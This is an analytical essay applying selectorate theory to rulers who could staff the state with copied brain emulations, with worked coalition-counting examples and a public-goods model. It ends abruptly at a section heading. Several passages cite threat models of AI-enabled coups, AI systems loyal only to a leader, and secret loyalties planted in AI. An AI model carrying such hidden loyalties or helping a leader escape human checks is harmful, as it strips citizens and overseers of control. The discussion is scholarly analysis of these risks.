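# Selectorate theory applied to rulers who can copy their key supporters

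## Why rulers need supporters, and what copying people would change

Selectorate theory, from political science, explains how a ruler treats a country by the number of people whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. Until now those people have been separate human beings, such as generals, police chiefs, party bosses and voters, and a ruler has had to win over and keep each one. If a few trusted people could be copied and run as software, a ruler could staff the state with the copies instead. Nobody can make such copies yet, but the effects on a country are worth considering early because, under selectorate theory, a ruler who needs fewer people has less reason to look after the rest.

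### Selectorate theory

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out the theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that a ruler wants above all to stay in office, and they describe any country as a set of nested groups with the ruler at the centre. The largest group is the residents, everyone who lives in the country. The selectorate (S) is the residents who have a say in choosing the ruler and could become one of the ruler's essential supporters. The winning coalition (W) is the essential supporters themselves, the members of the selectorate whose support the ruler must keep to stay in power.

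Support here means support the ruler cannot do without. A million people who cheer on the national holiday are not part of the winning coalition if the ruler would survive without them. The coalition can also extend well beyond an elite. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give the example of a two-party parliament with single-member districts. The prime minister needs half of the legislators, and each legislator needs about half of the voters in a district, so about a quarter of the voters are essential. In a military regime, the coalition may be a few dozen officers. The theory places both countries on a single scale of coalition size, with "democracy" and "dictatorship" as loose names for large and small coalitions.

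A ruler can reward supporters with private goods or public goods. Private goods, such as money, posts or privileges, go only to members of the winning coalition. Public goods, such as security, health, roads, courts and civil liberties, benefit everyone. The number of supporters determines which kind is the cheaper way to please them.

Suppose a ruler has 100 million crowns, and a road network would cost all of it and be worth 10,000 crowns to each resident. If 100 supporters are essential, the ruler can hand each of them 10,000 crowns in cash, spend one million in all and keep 99 million. The roads stay unbuilt. If a million supporters are essential, the same cash gift would cost 10 billion crowns, which the ruler does not have. Sharing out the 100 million would give each supporter 100 crowns, and every one of them would rather have the roads. The two methods break even at 10,000 supporters.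 The ruler is the same person in both cases, with the same budget and the same tastes. The cash bill grows with every additional supporter and the price of the roads does not, and most of the theory's predictions about public spending come from that difference. (The full mathematical model lets the ruler mix the two rewards, but the pull is in the same direction.)

The 99 million crowns are the ruler's discretionary resources, the revenue left to spend at will after paying for the coalition's loyalty. Free resources are revenue that does not depend on the population's willingness to work, such as oil income or foreign aid, and a ruler who lives on them loses less by neglecting the population. A small coalition and plenty of money make predatory rule possible, meaning rule that takes from the population to benefit the ruler and a few supporters. They do not make it inevitable, since a ruler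 could spend the 99 million on hospitals.

A ruler who pays a supporter 10,000 crowns still has much left over, so the supporter could seek a better offer from a challenger, a rival who tries to win over at least one member of the ruler's coalition. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) restates the original model as a game that repeats without end. In each round, the ruler and a challenger both propose a coalition and a package of public and private goods that the state can afford. The ruler falls if any member of the ruler's coalition prefers the challenger's package, which gives every essential supporter some bargaining power.

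Defecting is risky, though, because the challenger needs the defector's help today but, once in office, can choose a new coalition from the whole selectorate. Whether supporters keep their places then depends largely on affinity, a ruler's personal preference for some supporters over others. A sitting ruler's supporters have had time to learn whether the ruler prefers them, but nobody yet knows whom the challenger prefers. If the selectorate in the example numbers 100,000, a defector from a coalition of 100 has about one chance in a thousand of a place in the next coalition, while a defector from a coalition of 10,000 has one chance in ten. The defector from the smaller coalition stands to lose far more by switching sides, so the ruler can keep that person loyal for less.

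This is why a large selectorate helps a ruler whose coalition is small. Under the tsars, only aristocrats could hold senior office in Russia. The communists abolished the aristocracy, and Stalin could appoint almost anyone, including Nikita Khrushchev, who came from a peasant family. Stalin's subordinates therefore knew that many people could replace them.

Bueno de Mesquita has also used the case of Leopold II, who reigned in Belgium from 1865 to 1909 and ruled the Congo for much of that time. Under Leopold, Belgium extended the vote to all men, restricted child labour and gave workers the right to strike. In the Congo, he relied on a mercenary force that extracted ivory and rubber through forced labour, mutilation and murder. Selectorate theory explains this contrast first by the very different coalitions Leopold needed in each place, and only then by his character. The case is weak evidence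 for the theory, because racism, distance and the lack of any parliament in the Congo could explain much of the same contrast.

### Emulations, templates and copies

Rulers need many of their essential supporters for the work they do. A ruler cannot command every regiment or audit every tax office alone. Raising and training a replacement for an experienced general takes decades, a delay that copying people would remove.

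A brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes this from a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs without reproducing the internal processes that cause them. It gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent one. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none. The difference matters to a ruler who trusts a certain general to act in a certain way in a crisis that nobody has rehearsed, because an imitation of the general's past statements may fail in such a crisis.

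A template is the stored emulation of one person, and a copy is a running instance started from it. Copies of the same template begin with the same memories, skills and attachments, then become less alike as their experiences differ. Because copies start out fully trained, a ruler with a template of one good tax inspector and enough computers could have ten thousand good tax inspectors the same day.

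To make a template, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers would have to record how neurons behave in living brains, map the wiring of the brain to be copied, and build a computer model that fits both the recordings and the map. The mapping destroys the brain. Technicians fix it chemically after death, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, photograph them under a microscope and trace each neuron from one section to the next. So a ruler who used a trusted general as a template, by any method now foreseen, would have only the copies because the general would be dead.

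### Where the technology stands

No one has fully emulated the brain of any species. According to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*, a viable emulation must include the wiring diagram, certain non-neuronal cells, modulating systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and the changes in wiring that this activity causes. No existing model has all of these. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

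The fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, and researchers have mapped all of their connections. In 2024 a group at Berkeley used the map to build a model that reproduced parts of feeding and grooming, with activity patterns reasonably close to those of real flies. Schons points out that the group had to silence most of the virtual brain to get this result, and that the model did not fly, court or learn. *Connectomes*, a review of wiring maps, calls them necessary but not sufficient for a working model, because they omit whether a connection excites or inhibits the next neuron and how strong it is, so modellers have to infer both.

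Emulating a human brain is much further off. Human brains have some 86 billion neurons, and the largest piece imaged in enough detail to show individual synapses, the junctions between neurons, is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Software found roughly 16,000 cells in it, of which human reviewers had fully checked 104 when the data was first released. Recording neurons' activity is harder than mapping their structure, because it has to be done while the brain is alive, whereas a dead brain can be imaged slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues see no way to overcome the physical barriers to recording every neuron in a human brain with current or near-future technology. Researchers building a human emulation would probably have to infer much of what neurons do from their structure, which they cannot yet do reliably even in small animals.

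Two projects can sound closer to the goal than they are. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China published a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain, run on about 14,000 graphics processors at between 1/65 and 1/119 of real speed. The team estimated the wiring from brain scans far too coarse to show single cells. The project showed that computers can handle a network of that size, but the network did not copy any particular person's brain. In November 2026, Stanford University announced a plan to train an AI model of the human brain on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people (The Transmitter, *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*, 2026). Those scans cannot resolve individual neurons either, and the result would be a simulation by the definitions above.

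Forecasts for emulating a human brain mostly run to decades. In May 2026 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gave three to eight years for full emulations of the zebrafish and the fruit fly, and a few decades for a human one. Schons also expects a human emulation within the next few decades. These two estimates are hardly independent, since Schons led the work on the 2025 field report and an Allen Institute researcher is among its authors. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a separate research roadmap, puts a functional digital twin of the human brain twenty years away. Estimates differ even for mapping the wiring of a mouse brain. The McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, cites an estimate of another 10 to 15 years, while Schons thinks newer methods could do it in about five years for $100 million.

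The first human emulation might be a generic working brain that preserves nobody's personality, which would be useless to a ruler who wants copies of trusted people. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an online essay from 2026, stresses how hard it is to emulate a particular person. Most models so far hold the strength of each connection between neurons fixed, so they cannot learn or form memories. If the rules for how connections change were slightly wrong, the emulation might resemble the original person after long exposure to a drug, recognisable but with altered emotions and judgement.

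### Where the question comes from

The economist Robin Hanson described an economy of copied people in *If Uploads Come First*, a 1994 essay in the magazine Extropy. "Upload" is Hanson's word for an emulation. The essay is mostly about wages. Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who agrees to make a copy whenever the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living. A few lawyers who reason like this would push the wage down to the lowest any of them would accept, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers could be copies of one person. If the earliest uploads got far enough ahead of later ones, billions of copies of a few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job.

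A labour force copied from a few dozen minds would obviously be valuable to a ruler, but Hanson was not writing about rulers. He sees no clear military implications beyond the dangers of a sudden transition, and treats upload soldiers as another example of cheap labour.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes how a state could copy saved emulations billions of times to staff an "ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force", and could keep replacing the working copies with fresh ones before their opinions drifted. Shulman thought that such a state might enforce a liberal democratic constitution or might create a permanent totalitarianism. The paper is a seven-page sketch and leaves open which is more likely. Selectorate theory is useful here because it deals with what rulers have reason to do with their power.

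Recent writers have applied similar reasoning to AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that even dictators now rely on a coalition to administer the state and prevent uprisings, and that its members can abandon or overthrow a leader who disappoints them. Loyal automated armies and bureaucracies could end that reliance. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that leaders who could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them would also not need human supporters to seize power in a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) examines states' wider dependence on their citizens' labour, taxes and military service, which it says accounts for much of what governments do for ordinary people. A ruler could escape one kind of dependence and not the other, since a ruler with an army of copies might still need citizens' taxes, and one with a fully automated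 economy might still rely on human generals.

No published model appears to apply selectorate theory to copied people. Formal models of coalitions assume that supporters are distinct human beings, and the literature on emulations does not model winning coalitions. Combining the two is therefore untested, and the conclusions here can hold only to the extent that a theory of human supporters also fits groups of identical copies.

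It also rests on the working assumption that a ruler can obtain copies able to command troops, run ministries and keep power stations going about as well as the people they came from. There are serious reasons to doubt this. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulations will probably arrive after AI that matches human abilities in general, and will cost far more to run than AI doing the same work, so a ruler might never bother with them. The assumption covers only competence, so a copy that can do a general's job may still want something in return.

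## Deciding who is still essential when supporters can be copied

A copied general may want something in return for loyal service, but the ruler has to provide it only if the general is essential. Applying selectorate theory therefore starts with finding W, the size of the winning coalition, and copying makes this harder. If ten thousand copies of one tax inspector collect the revenue, the ruler might depend on ten thousand supporters, on one, or on the technician who can switch them all off. These answers lead to very different predictions about the ruler's behavior.

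### Four ways to count

In a head count, every running copy is an essential supporter. The main reason to count this way is that copies grow apart. A copy that has commanded a border garrison for five years has friends, grievances and a knowledge of the ground that a fresh copy would lack. A single copy may also be in a position to do great damage. Forethought points out that some past coups succeeded with just a few battalions, so the copy commanding the troops nearest the palace may matter more than a hundred others. (In an election the count would also depend on the voting law. One participant in *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of democracy among emulations, suggested dividing a person's vote among that person's copies.)

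A template count treats all the copies of one person as a single supporter, because they will tend to decide alike. A thousand copies started this morning and asked the same question should give nearly the same answer. The ruler could even learn that answer in advance, since Shulman describes testing copies' loyalty through staged situations, exhaustive psychological tests and direct inspection of their software. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, a book-length forecast of a society of emulations, calls all the copies of one original a clan. He expects copies to trust their clan more than people now trust their families, and clans to act as single units in politics and wage bargaining. A ruler in such a society would deal with clans much as rulers now deal with generals. The template count is less convincing once copies have spent years in different posts, and it is uncertain whether even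 new copies would rebel together.

A controller count includes only the people who control the templates and the machines, not the copies. A human general who falls out with the ruler can go into hiding or call on old comrades, but a copy runs only while somebody supplies it with a computer, and that person can pause it, delete it or restart it from a state saved before the quarrel. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), a mathematical model of bargaining between people and AI, supports counting the controllers. In its model, a small elite that controls computing and its supply chain stays better off than it was before AI until the AI can almost do without the elite, even if the AI has no regard for the elite's interests. The rest of the population has no such protection. The elite in the model bargains directly with the AI, with no ruler between them, so the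 result applies here only by analogy.

*On selectorate theory and the narrowing window*, a forum post that also predicts AI will shrink winning coalitions, stresses that AI depends on centralised infrastructure that is easy to attack. But being able to attack that infrastructure does not make someone a supporter, since a foreign air force could bomb a data centre without ever belonging to the ruler's coalition. The people who run the data centre count as essential because the ruler needs them to keep running it.

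In a ruler-only count, only the ruler is essential, because copies of the ruler fill every important post. Hanson thinks strong central rulers are more feasible among emulations partly for this reason. A ruler could put "spurs", copies that last about a working day, into the posts that need the most trust. Forethought describes a similar outcome in which the leader of a successful coup replaces even the closest allies with loyal AI systems.

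The ruler-only count has a serious difficulty. If the scan destroys the brain, as Hanson expects the first scans to do, the original ruler would be dead and one of the copies would have to inherit the office. The other copies would be just as ambitious and have an equally good claim. A ruler who survived the scan would have a better claim than the copies, but they would want the office just as much. Selectorate theory gives no reason to expect a thousand people who all want to rule to leave the office to one of them. Spurs, which are copies that run for only a few hours, would reduce the danger because they would have little time to plot. Copies would also know only what the ruler knew, so most rulers' copies could not do specialized work such as operating a power station.

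### The refusal test

No single way of counting supporters suits every regime. In *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001), a ruler falls if coalition members defect to a rival and the ruler cannot quickly replace them. We can use this condition to choose a way of counting by asking what would happen if a particular person or group switched their support to a challenger. Could the ruler be removed as a result? Could the ruler replace them, and how fast? Who would decide on the replacement?

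Speed matters because the ruler has a deadline. If the palace guard changes sides, the ruler may have an hour. If the tax office stops work, the ruler can live on reserves for months. A person or group is essential when replacing them takes longer than the ruler can last without them. Copying cuts the time needed to replace a general from decades to minutes, so it can remove generals from the coalition even if armies matter as much as ever. (Minutes may still be too slow if the general's copies have already surrounded the palace.)

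Before supporters could be copied, the question of who decides which of them are essential rarely arose, because rulers generally appointed their own generals. Once a general is a program, someone has to stop the old copy and start the new one. If the ruler needs a technician to do this, the ruler can replace the general only while the technician agrees. The power to bring down the ruler has then passed from the general to the technician.

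The refusal test distinguishes people who do the ruler's work from people who hold a veto over the ruler. Leopold did not need the support of the Congo's forced labourers, only that of the mercenaries who drove them, whom Bueno de Mesquita put at 200 Europeans in Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022). Every adult in Saddam Hussein's Iraq had the vote, but Saddam depended on the Republican Guard and his close kinsmen. Ten thousand copied tax inspectors would be in much the same position as the Congo's labourers. Revenue would stop if they all stopped working, but the ruler could restart them from the template the same afternoon. The only technician able to restart them could be essential even if the job took ten minutes a month.

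Some officials have influence that falls short of a veto. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that officials apply the law with discretion, which helps keep even harsh states responsive to human needs. A police clerk who loses an arrest warrant may save a family, but the clerk cannot bring down the ruler and so does not belong in the winning coalition, W. Replacing such clerks with obedient copies could make a country much crueller without changing the size of W.

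Many people can pass the test only as a group. No single voter could have kept Bill Clinton out of office in 1992, but enough of his voters together could have. About 43% of voters chose him and 38% chose George Bush. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that Clinton's winning coalition may have been only as many of his supporters as he needed to get just past Bush's 38%. Similarly, if a control room has twelve operators and any five can keep it running, the ruler needs five of them, but it does not matter which.

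### What voting blocs suggest

Selectorate theorists had to decide how to count people who act together before anyone applied the theory to copies. In many Indian constituencies, according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a local patron can deliver a whole bloc of votes. The prime minister's party therefore needs only a fairly small number of patrons, although the coalition it needs appears enormous. For this reason they score India at 0.75 for coalition size, while its score for democracy, on a scale that also runs up to 1, is generally between 0.90 and 0.95. They make the same argument about New York under Boss Tweed, Chicago under Mayor Daley, and Mexico under the PRI, which held the presidency until 2000. Many people cast real votes in these places, but politicians had to satisfy those who could deliver or withhold the votes in bulk.

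Bloc voting is a good precedent for counting many supporters as one, but a weaker precedent for the template count. A patron can ask the prime minister for a road and take the village's votes to another party if the road is never built. A stored template is a file and can do neither. Whoever decides which copies run is in the position most like the patron's, so the comparison mostly favours the controller count. The exception would be a clan whose copies had chosen a spokesman and would join the spokesman in refusing to cooperate. Hanson's clans might be organised this way.

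Work on blocs also explains how a ruler can hold a group together without watching each member. Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2009), in *Pivotal Patronage*, model a party that promises a prize, such as a new public building, to whichever of three precincts gives it the most votes. The party sees each precinct's total but not how any individual voted. Suppose that each precinct has nine voters and that all 27 vote for the party, which needs only 14 to win. No single voter can change the result, but one who defects puts their precinct a vote behind the other two and cuts its chance of the prize from one in three to zero. Loyalty is therefore worth a third of the prize to every voter, including those who would prefer the other party to win.

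Chicago's Democratic organisation did something close to this by giving each ward leader a say in its committees in proportion to the votes the ward had delivered.

The method works when the party can identify the groups, observe how much support each one gives, and reward one without rewarding the others. Templates would meet these conditions unusually well, since the ruler could label every copy and record its work. *Motivating political support with group-based rewards* (Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2019) extends the idea from votes to effort. Tying a prize to each group's observed effort gives members a reason to work even though one person's effort barely affects the overall contest. A ruler could offer extra computing time to the copies of whichever template did best. The reward might be less necessary than in Chicago, though, because fresh copies of one template start out with the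 same opinions, unlike voters in a ward.

A large, loyal group can also be dispensable. If everyone in one of the three precincts switched to the other party, the first party would still win by 18 votes to nine. Similarly, a ruler with three templates that can do one another's jobs could lose any one of them and stay in power. Having more templates can therefore reduce the number of essential supporters, if the templates are substitutes. Stalin had a similar advantage with human supporters because he had a huge pool of possible replacements.

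Parties that reward groups also gain from having several of them. *Prizes, Groups and Pivotal Voting in a Poisson Voting Game* (Smith, LaGatta and Bueno de Mesquita, 2012) generalizes the precinct model. In its model, a party does best with five groups of roughly equal size if everyone in the winning group can enjoy the prize without using it up. If the party has to reward each member separately, it prefers many small contests. The figure of five comes from a model of elections, and nothing suggests it would also be the best number of templates.

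### From 300 supporters to three

In an invented regime, the ruler relies on 300 people, all of them essential: 110 in the army, 70 in the police, 40 in the tax office, 30 in the courts and 50 in industry. The ruler obtains templates of a general, a police chief and a senior civil servant. Copies of the general fill the army posts, copies of the police chief fill the police posts, and copies of the civil servant fill the posts in the tax office, the courts and most of industry. Copies now hold 288 of the 300 posts. The other 12 belong to the engineers who run the power stations, and the ruler has no template for their work.

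The change also creates new jobs. Four technicians run the brain scanners and 20 people run the data centres. Two of these 20 hold the digital keys for starting and stopping copies, and every such order needs both of them. Including the engineers, 36 people now work on the machines. The following table applies the refusal test to them.

| Group | People | How long the ruler could last without them | Time needed to replace them | Number essential |
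|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner technicians | 4 | Several years | One year | 0 |
| Data centre maintenance staff | 18 | One month | Two weeks | 0 |
| Key holders | 2 | A few hours, if they side with a challenger | Six months | 2 |
| Power engineers | 12 | Three days, on backup generators | Three months | 5 |

The scanner technicians did the regime's most remarkable work, but the ruler now has the templates and can do without new ones for a long time. The ruler can replace the maintenance staff before the machines fail. Both key holders are essential because either can block an order. The ruler also needs any five of the 12 engineers to keep the power on.

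W then depends on how the copies are counted:

| Way of counting | Copies or templates | People at the machines | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before copying | None | None | 300 officials |
| Head count | 288 | 7 | 295 |
| Template count | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Controller count | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Ruler-only count | 0 | 0 | 0 |

W is zero in the last row only if copies of the ruler also hold the keys and run the power stations. If the copies replaced only the general, the police chief and the civil servant, W would still be seven.

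An analyst choosing between the template count and the controller count has to test each template separately, and need not use the same count for the whole regime. If the civil servant's copies stopped work, the ruler could live on reserves while the key holders replaced them. Copies of the general might also be able to replace the police chief's copies. The key holders could shut down the general's copies within minutes, but perhaps not if those copies commanded the soldiers guarding the data centre. If they couldn't shut them down, the general would be essential and the other two templates would not, which would make W eight.

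The head count is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose the ruler starts another 10,000 copies of the civil servant to chase unpaid taxes. The new copies would give nobody more power to remove the ruler, and the same two people could switch them all off, so a census of vetoes would not change. But the head count would jump from 295 to 10,295, wrongly suggesting that the ruler now had to please a much broader coalition and would spend more on the public. The head count would be right only if each copy had become too hard to replace, for example because it had learned things on the job that nobody had saved.

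W should include the seven people at the machines, who could bring the regime down in days. They are easy to miss because they have no rank and make no political decisions. Saying that W has fallen from 300 to three is the opposite mistake, because it counts only the templates and leaves these seven out. Counting all 36 would also be wrong, since 29 of them are surplus or replaceable. An estimate of W should also state the period it covers. Further up the supply chain, the makers of computer chips could not bring the regime down in a week, but they might do so over several years if machines wore out and the ruler failed to find another supplier.

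Small technical changes could alter the result more than large changes in staff. If the ruler took over the keys, W under the controller count would drop from seven to five, even though every official and copy stayed in post. The ruler could then do without the five engineers by scanning one of them, but this would require the scanner technicians' help and, with present methods, would kill the engineer. W would then be zero, even if the ruler had not been copied.

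Even that count could be wrong. Forethought warns that the people who build AI systems could give them secret loyalties that are very hard to detect. If a technician could similarly tamper with the general's template before the first copy started, the technician might command the army without appearing on any list of the ruler's supporters.

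## How much the public gets when fewer supporters are essential

Once we have a figure for W, we can use selectorate theory to estimate how much the public will get. The earlier example of the ruler with 100 million crowns treated revenue as fixed. But most governments raise revenue mainly through taxes, and people who are ill or cut off from markets earn less and pay less tax. A ruler who stops building roads therefore loses some income. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) includes that loss in a version of the theory simple enough to solve by hand.

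### The model

Like the original model, this one repeats without end. In each round the ruler buys some public goods and gives each essential supporter the same amount of private goods. The following table defines the symbols and gives the values from the paper's own numerical example. (The paper has no currency, so "crowns" are added here to keep the example concrete.)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
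|---|---|---|
| N | Residents, all of whom pay tax | 10,000 |
| S | Selectorate | 10,000 |
| W | Essential supporters | Varies |
| R | Free resources, such as oil income, in each round | 1,000 crowns |
| r | Tax rate | 0.5 |
| p | Price of one unit of public goods | 200 crowns |
| δ | Weight people give to the next round, compared with this one | 0.5 |
| g | Units of public goods | Chosen by the ruler |
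| z | Private goods for each essential supporter | Chosen by the ruler |

A resident earns √g crowns, so public goods raise everybody's income, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. With 100 units, a resident earns 10 crowns and pays five in tax. With 400 units, the resident earns 20 and pays ten. A government that spends all its revenue has this budget:

R + N·r·√g = p·g + W·z

The left side is revenue, which is free resources plus taxes. The right side is spending on public goods and on private goods for W people. A ruler who spends less than the revenue keeps the difference as discretionary resources.

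An essential supporter's satisfaction in one round is √g + √z. Everyone else's is √g, because they receive no private goods. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith chose square roots to keep the mathematics easy, so the results below show how the parts of the theory fit together and are not forecasts for any real country.

A challenger trying to win over one of the ruler's supporters has no reason to hold back any revenue in the first round. The challenger's best offer, written (ĝ, ẑ), therefore spends all of it on the mix of public and private goods that most satisfies a coalition of W people. If the ruler had to match this offer in full, no revenue would be left.

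The ruler can offer supporters less because the challenger's offer holds for only one round. A challenger who takes office can switch to preferred supporters, so a defector has only a W/S chance of a lasting place. Promising the defector a permanent place would not help, because everyone knows the new ruler would gain by breaking the promise. In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita give the example of Fidel Castro, who appointed 21 ministers on taking power in 1959. Two had left office by the end of the year and four more left in 1960, and Castro had several of his closest associates from the revolution executed.

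A supporter compares one very good round followed by an uncertain future with a steady income from the present ruler. The ruler survives by making the two equally attractive, which requires

√z = k(√ĝ + √ẑ − √g), where k = (1−δ)/(1−δW/S)

The bracket measures how far the ruler's public goods, on their own, fall short of everything the challenger offers. The ruler has to make up a fraction k of that shortfall with private goods. If everyone in the selectorate were essential, k would be 1 and the ruler would have to make up all of it. With a very small coalition, k is close to 1−δ, which is one half in this example. (A larger selectorate also lowers k.)

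Many combinations of public and private goods satisfy this condition, and the ruler wants the cheapest. It is the one for which

√z = (p√g − N·r/2)/W

At this point, an extra crown spent on public goods, after allowing for the tax it brings back, pleases the supporters exactly as much as an extra crown spent on private goods. If it pleased them less, the ruler could save money by buying fewer public goods and more private goods. W is in the denominator because the ruler has to buy private goods separately for each of the W supporters.

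Real policies often mix the two kinds of reward, and a ruler can shift the mixture without ending any policy. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) cite Robert Bates's account of farming policy in many African countries. State marketing boards bought crops at fixed prices, usually below the world price, and governments then offered farmers cheap loans, fertiliser and seed to keep production up. A higher price would have benefited every farmer, but governments could direct the subsidies to farmers who supported them.

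### A ruler with 300 essential supporters

The results in this part and the next come from solving the paper's equations with the values above, before adding any threat of revolt. They do not appear in the paper.

Suppose W is 300. The challenger's best offer is 499 units of public goods and 43 crowns for each supporter. This would cost 112,700 crowns, which is all the revenue the country would produce with that many public goods. It would give each supporter satisfaction of 22.34 from public goods and 6.56 from private goods, or 28.89 in all.

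Since W/S is 0.03, k is 0.5/0.985, or about 0.508. The ruler's two conditions are then

√z = 0.508(28.89 − √g)

√z = (200√g − 2,500)/300

Both hold when √g is 19.59 and √z is 4.72, so the ruler provides 384 units of public goods and pays each supporter about 22 crowns. Revenue is 98,900 crowns. Public goods cost 76,700 and private goods 6,700, which leaves the ruler 15,500 crowns, or 16% of revenue.

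We can check that no supporter would gain by defecting. A loyal supporter gets 19.59 from public goods and 4.72 from private goods, or 24.31 in total, in every round. With δ at 0.5, all future rounds together count for as much as the present one (a half, plus a quarter, plus an eighth and so on), so loyalty is worth 48.6. A defector gets 28.89 in the first round. In each later round, the defector gets 19.59 from public goods and has a 3% chance of getting the private goods, for an average of 19.73. Defecting is therefore also worth 48.6, so the 24.31 the ruler gives each supporter per round is just enough to keep them loyal, even though the challenger offered 28.89.

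### From 5,000 supporters to none

The same calculation gives these results for other coalition sizes. Amounts in crowns, except pay per supporter, are rounded to the nearest hundred, so some rows do not add up exactly.

| Essential supporters (W) | Units of public goods | Pay per supporter | Revenue | Cost of public goods | Cost of private goods | Kept by the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
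| 5,000 | 611 | 0.24 | 124,600 | 122,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 (1%) |
| 300 | 384 | 22 | 98,900 | 76,700 | 6,700 | 15,500 (16%) |
| 30 | 224 | 268 | 75,800 | 44,700 | 8,000 | 23,000 (30%) |
| 3 | 176 | 2,688 | 67,400 | 35,300 | 8,100 | 24,100 (36%) |
| 0 | 156 | None | 63,500 | 31,300 | 0 | 32,300 (51%) |

The last row is outside the model because a challenger has nobody to win over when no supporter is essential. It shows what a ruler who wanted only money would do if they could not be removed.

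As a check, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report two points on the same curve, about 233 units of public goods for a coalition of 39 and 465 for one of 662. Solving the equations for those sizes gives 234 and 469.

Reducing the number of essential supporters from 300 to three cuts public goods by more than half. Residents' incomes and the satisfaction of people outside the coalition both fall by about a third, because both depend on the square root of the amount of public goods (g). Revenue also falls by about a third because the population is poorer, but the ruler keeps 55% more than before, so a ruler can gain personally from a policy that shrinks the economy.

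Three supporters cost the ruler slightly more in total than 300 did, because each receives about 120 times as much. A challenger who needed only three people could divide the country's entire surplus among them, so the ruler has to pay supporters well to keep them. Going from 30 supporters to three also saves nothing on pay, and the ruler's small gain comes from cutting public goods. Only getting rid of the last essential supporters would save the roughly 8,000 crowns. All of this assumes that copies bargain as people do.

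The table also shows how much the estimate depends on the counting method. If the invented regime of the previous section had this country's population and prices, its ruler would provide 382 units of public goods by the head count, 194 by the template count, 187 by the controller count and 156 by the ruler-only count. An analyst who wrongly used the head count would expect almost no change. Choosing between the template count and the controller count can be difficult, but the choice would change the estimate by only seven units.

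Britain in the nineteenth century moved in the opposite direction, according to a study by Gary Cox that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues cite. Early in the century some constituencies had only a handful of voters, and much of the House of Commons' business was bills that members proposed for particular constituents. Reforms then created large constituencies of roughly equal size. Bribery and private bills declined, and governments made more policy for the country as a whole. The case illustrates the model but is weak evidence for it, because much else changed in Britain over the same period.

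### Why public goods stop falling

Public goods fall quickly at first as the coalition shrinks, but they level off at about 156 units because they also raise tax revenue. Each unit costs the ruler 200 crowns. The first brings in 5,000 crowns of tax and the hundredth about 250, but from about the 157th onwards each brings in less than 200. A ruler who cared only about money would therefore buy 156 units, even with no supporters to please.

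A ruler with 300 essential supporters keeps buying public goods up to 384 units. The last unit costs 200 crowns and returns about 128, a loss of 72. The ruler accepts this loss because the supporters also value public goods, and satisfying all 300 equally well with cash would cost more. If copies replace most of the supporters, the ruler no longer has a reason to buy the last 200 or so units, but still has the same reason to buy the first 156. A smaller coalition on its own should therefore leave the public with much less, but not with nothing.

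The economist Mancur Olson had already given a similar explanation of why selfish rulers provide anything at all. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) describes China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed people heavily but also used his army to suppress bandits, and most people in his territory seem to have preferred him to the bandits. Olson asks why people would prefer a warlord who stayed and kept taxing them to bandits who robbed them and left.

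He answers that the two thieves have different reasons to care whether their victims prosper. A roving bandit takes everything, since the next bandit will take whatever is left. People who expect to be robbed of everything produce little, and soon there is little to steal. A "stationary bandit" who controls a territory and keeps other thieves out can take from the same people every year. Such a ruler gains by taking only part of what people produce, so that they have a reason to produce more, and by spending some of the proceeds on order and other public goods that increase the next year's taxes.

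Olson also gives a rule for how much a stationary bandit will spend on public goods. A ruler who collects one third of national income gets one third of any increase in income that a public good produces. The ruler will therefore spend another crown only if it raises national income by at least three crowns, because the ruler's third of that is one crown. In general, the ruler stops spending when the last crown raises national income by one crown divided by the ruler's share.

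The ruler in the table obeys this rule exactly. The tax rate is one half, so the ruler should stop when another crown of public goods adds two crowns to national income, and this happens at 156 units. For the country as a whole, further spending would be worthwhile until another crown added only one crown of income, which happens at 625 units. The ruler with no essential supporters provides a quarter of that amount, and the ruler who needs 5,000 supporters provides almost all of it. (Even 625 is too low if people value public goods for their own sake as well as for the income they bring.)

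Olson objects to calling this kind of rule a "predatory state." He compares the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf that preys on elk. A ruler can be predatory in the sense used here and still pay for clinics and police, so good clinics are poor evidence that a country's ruler answers to many people.

### What McGuire and Olson add

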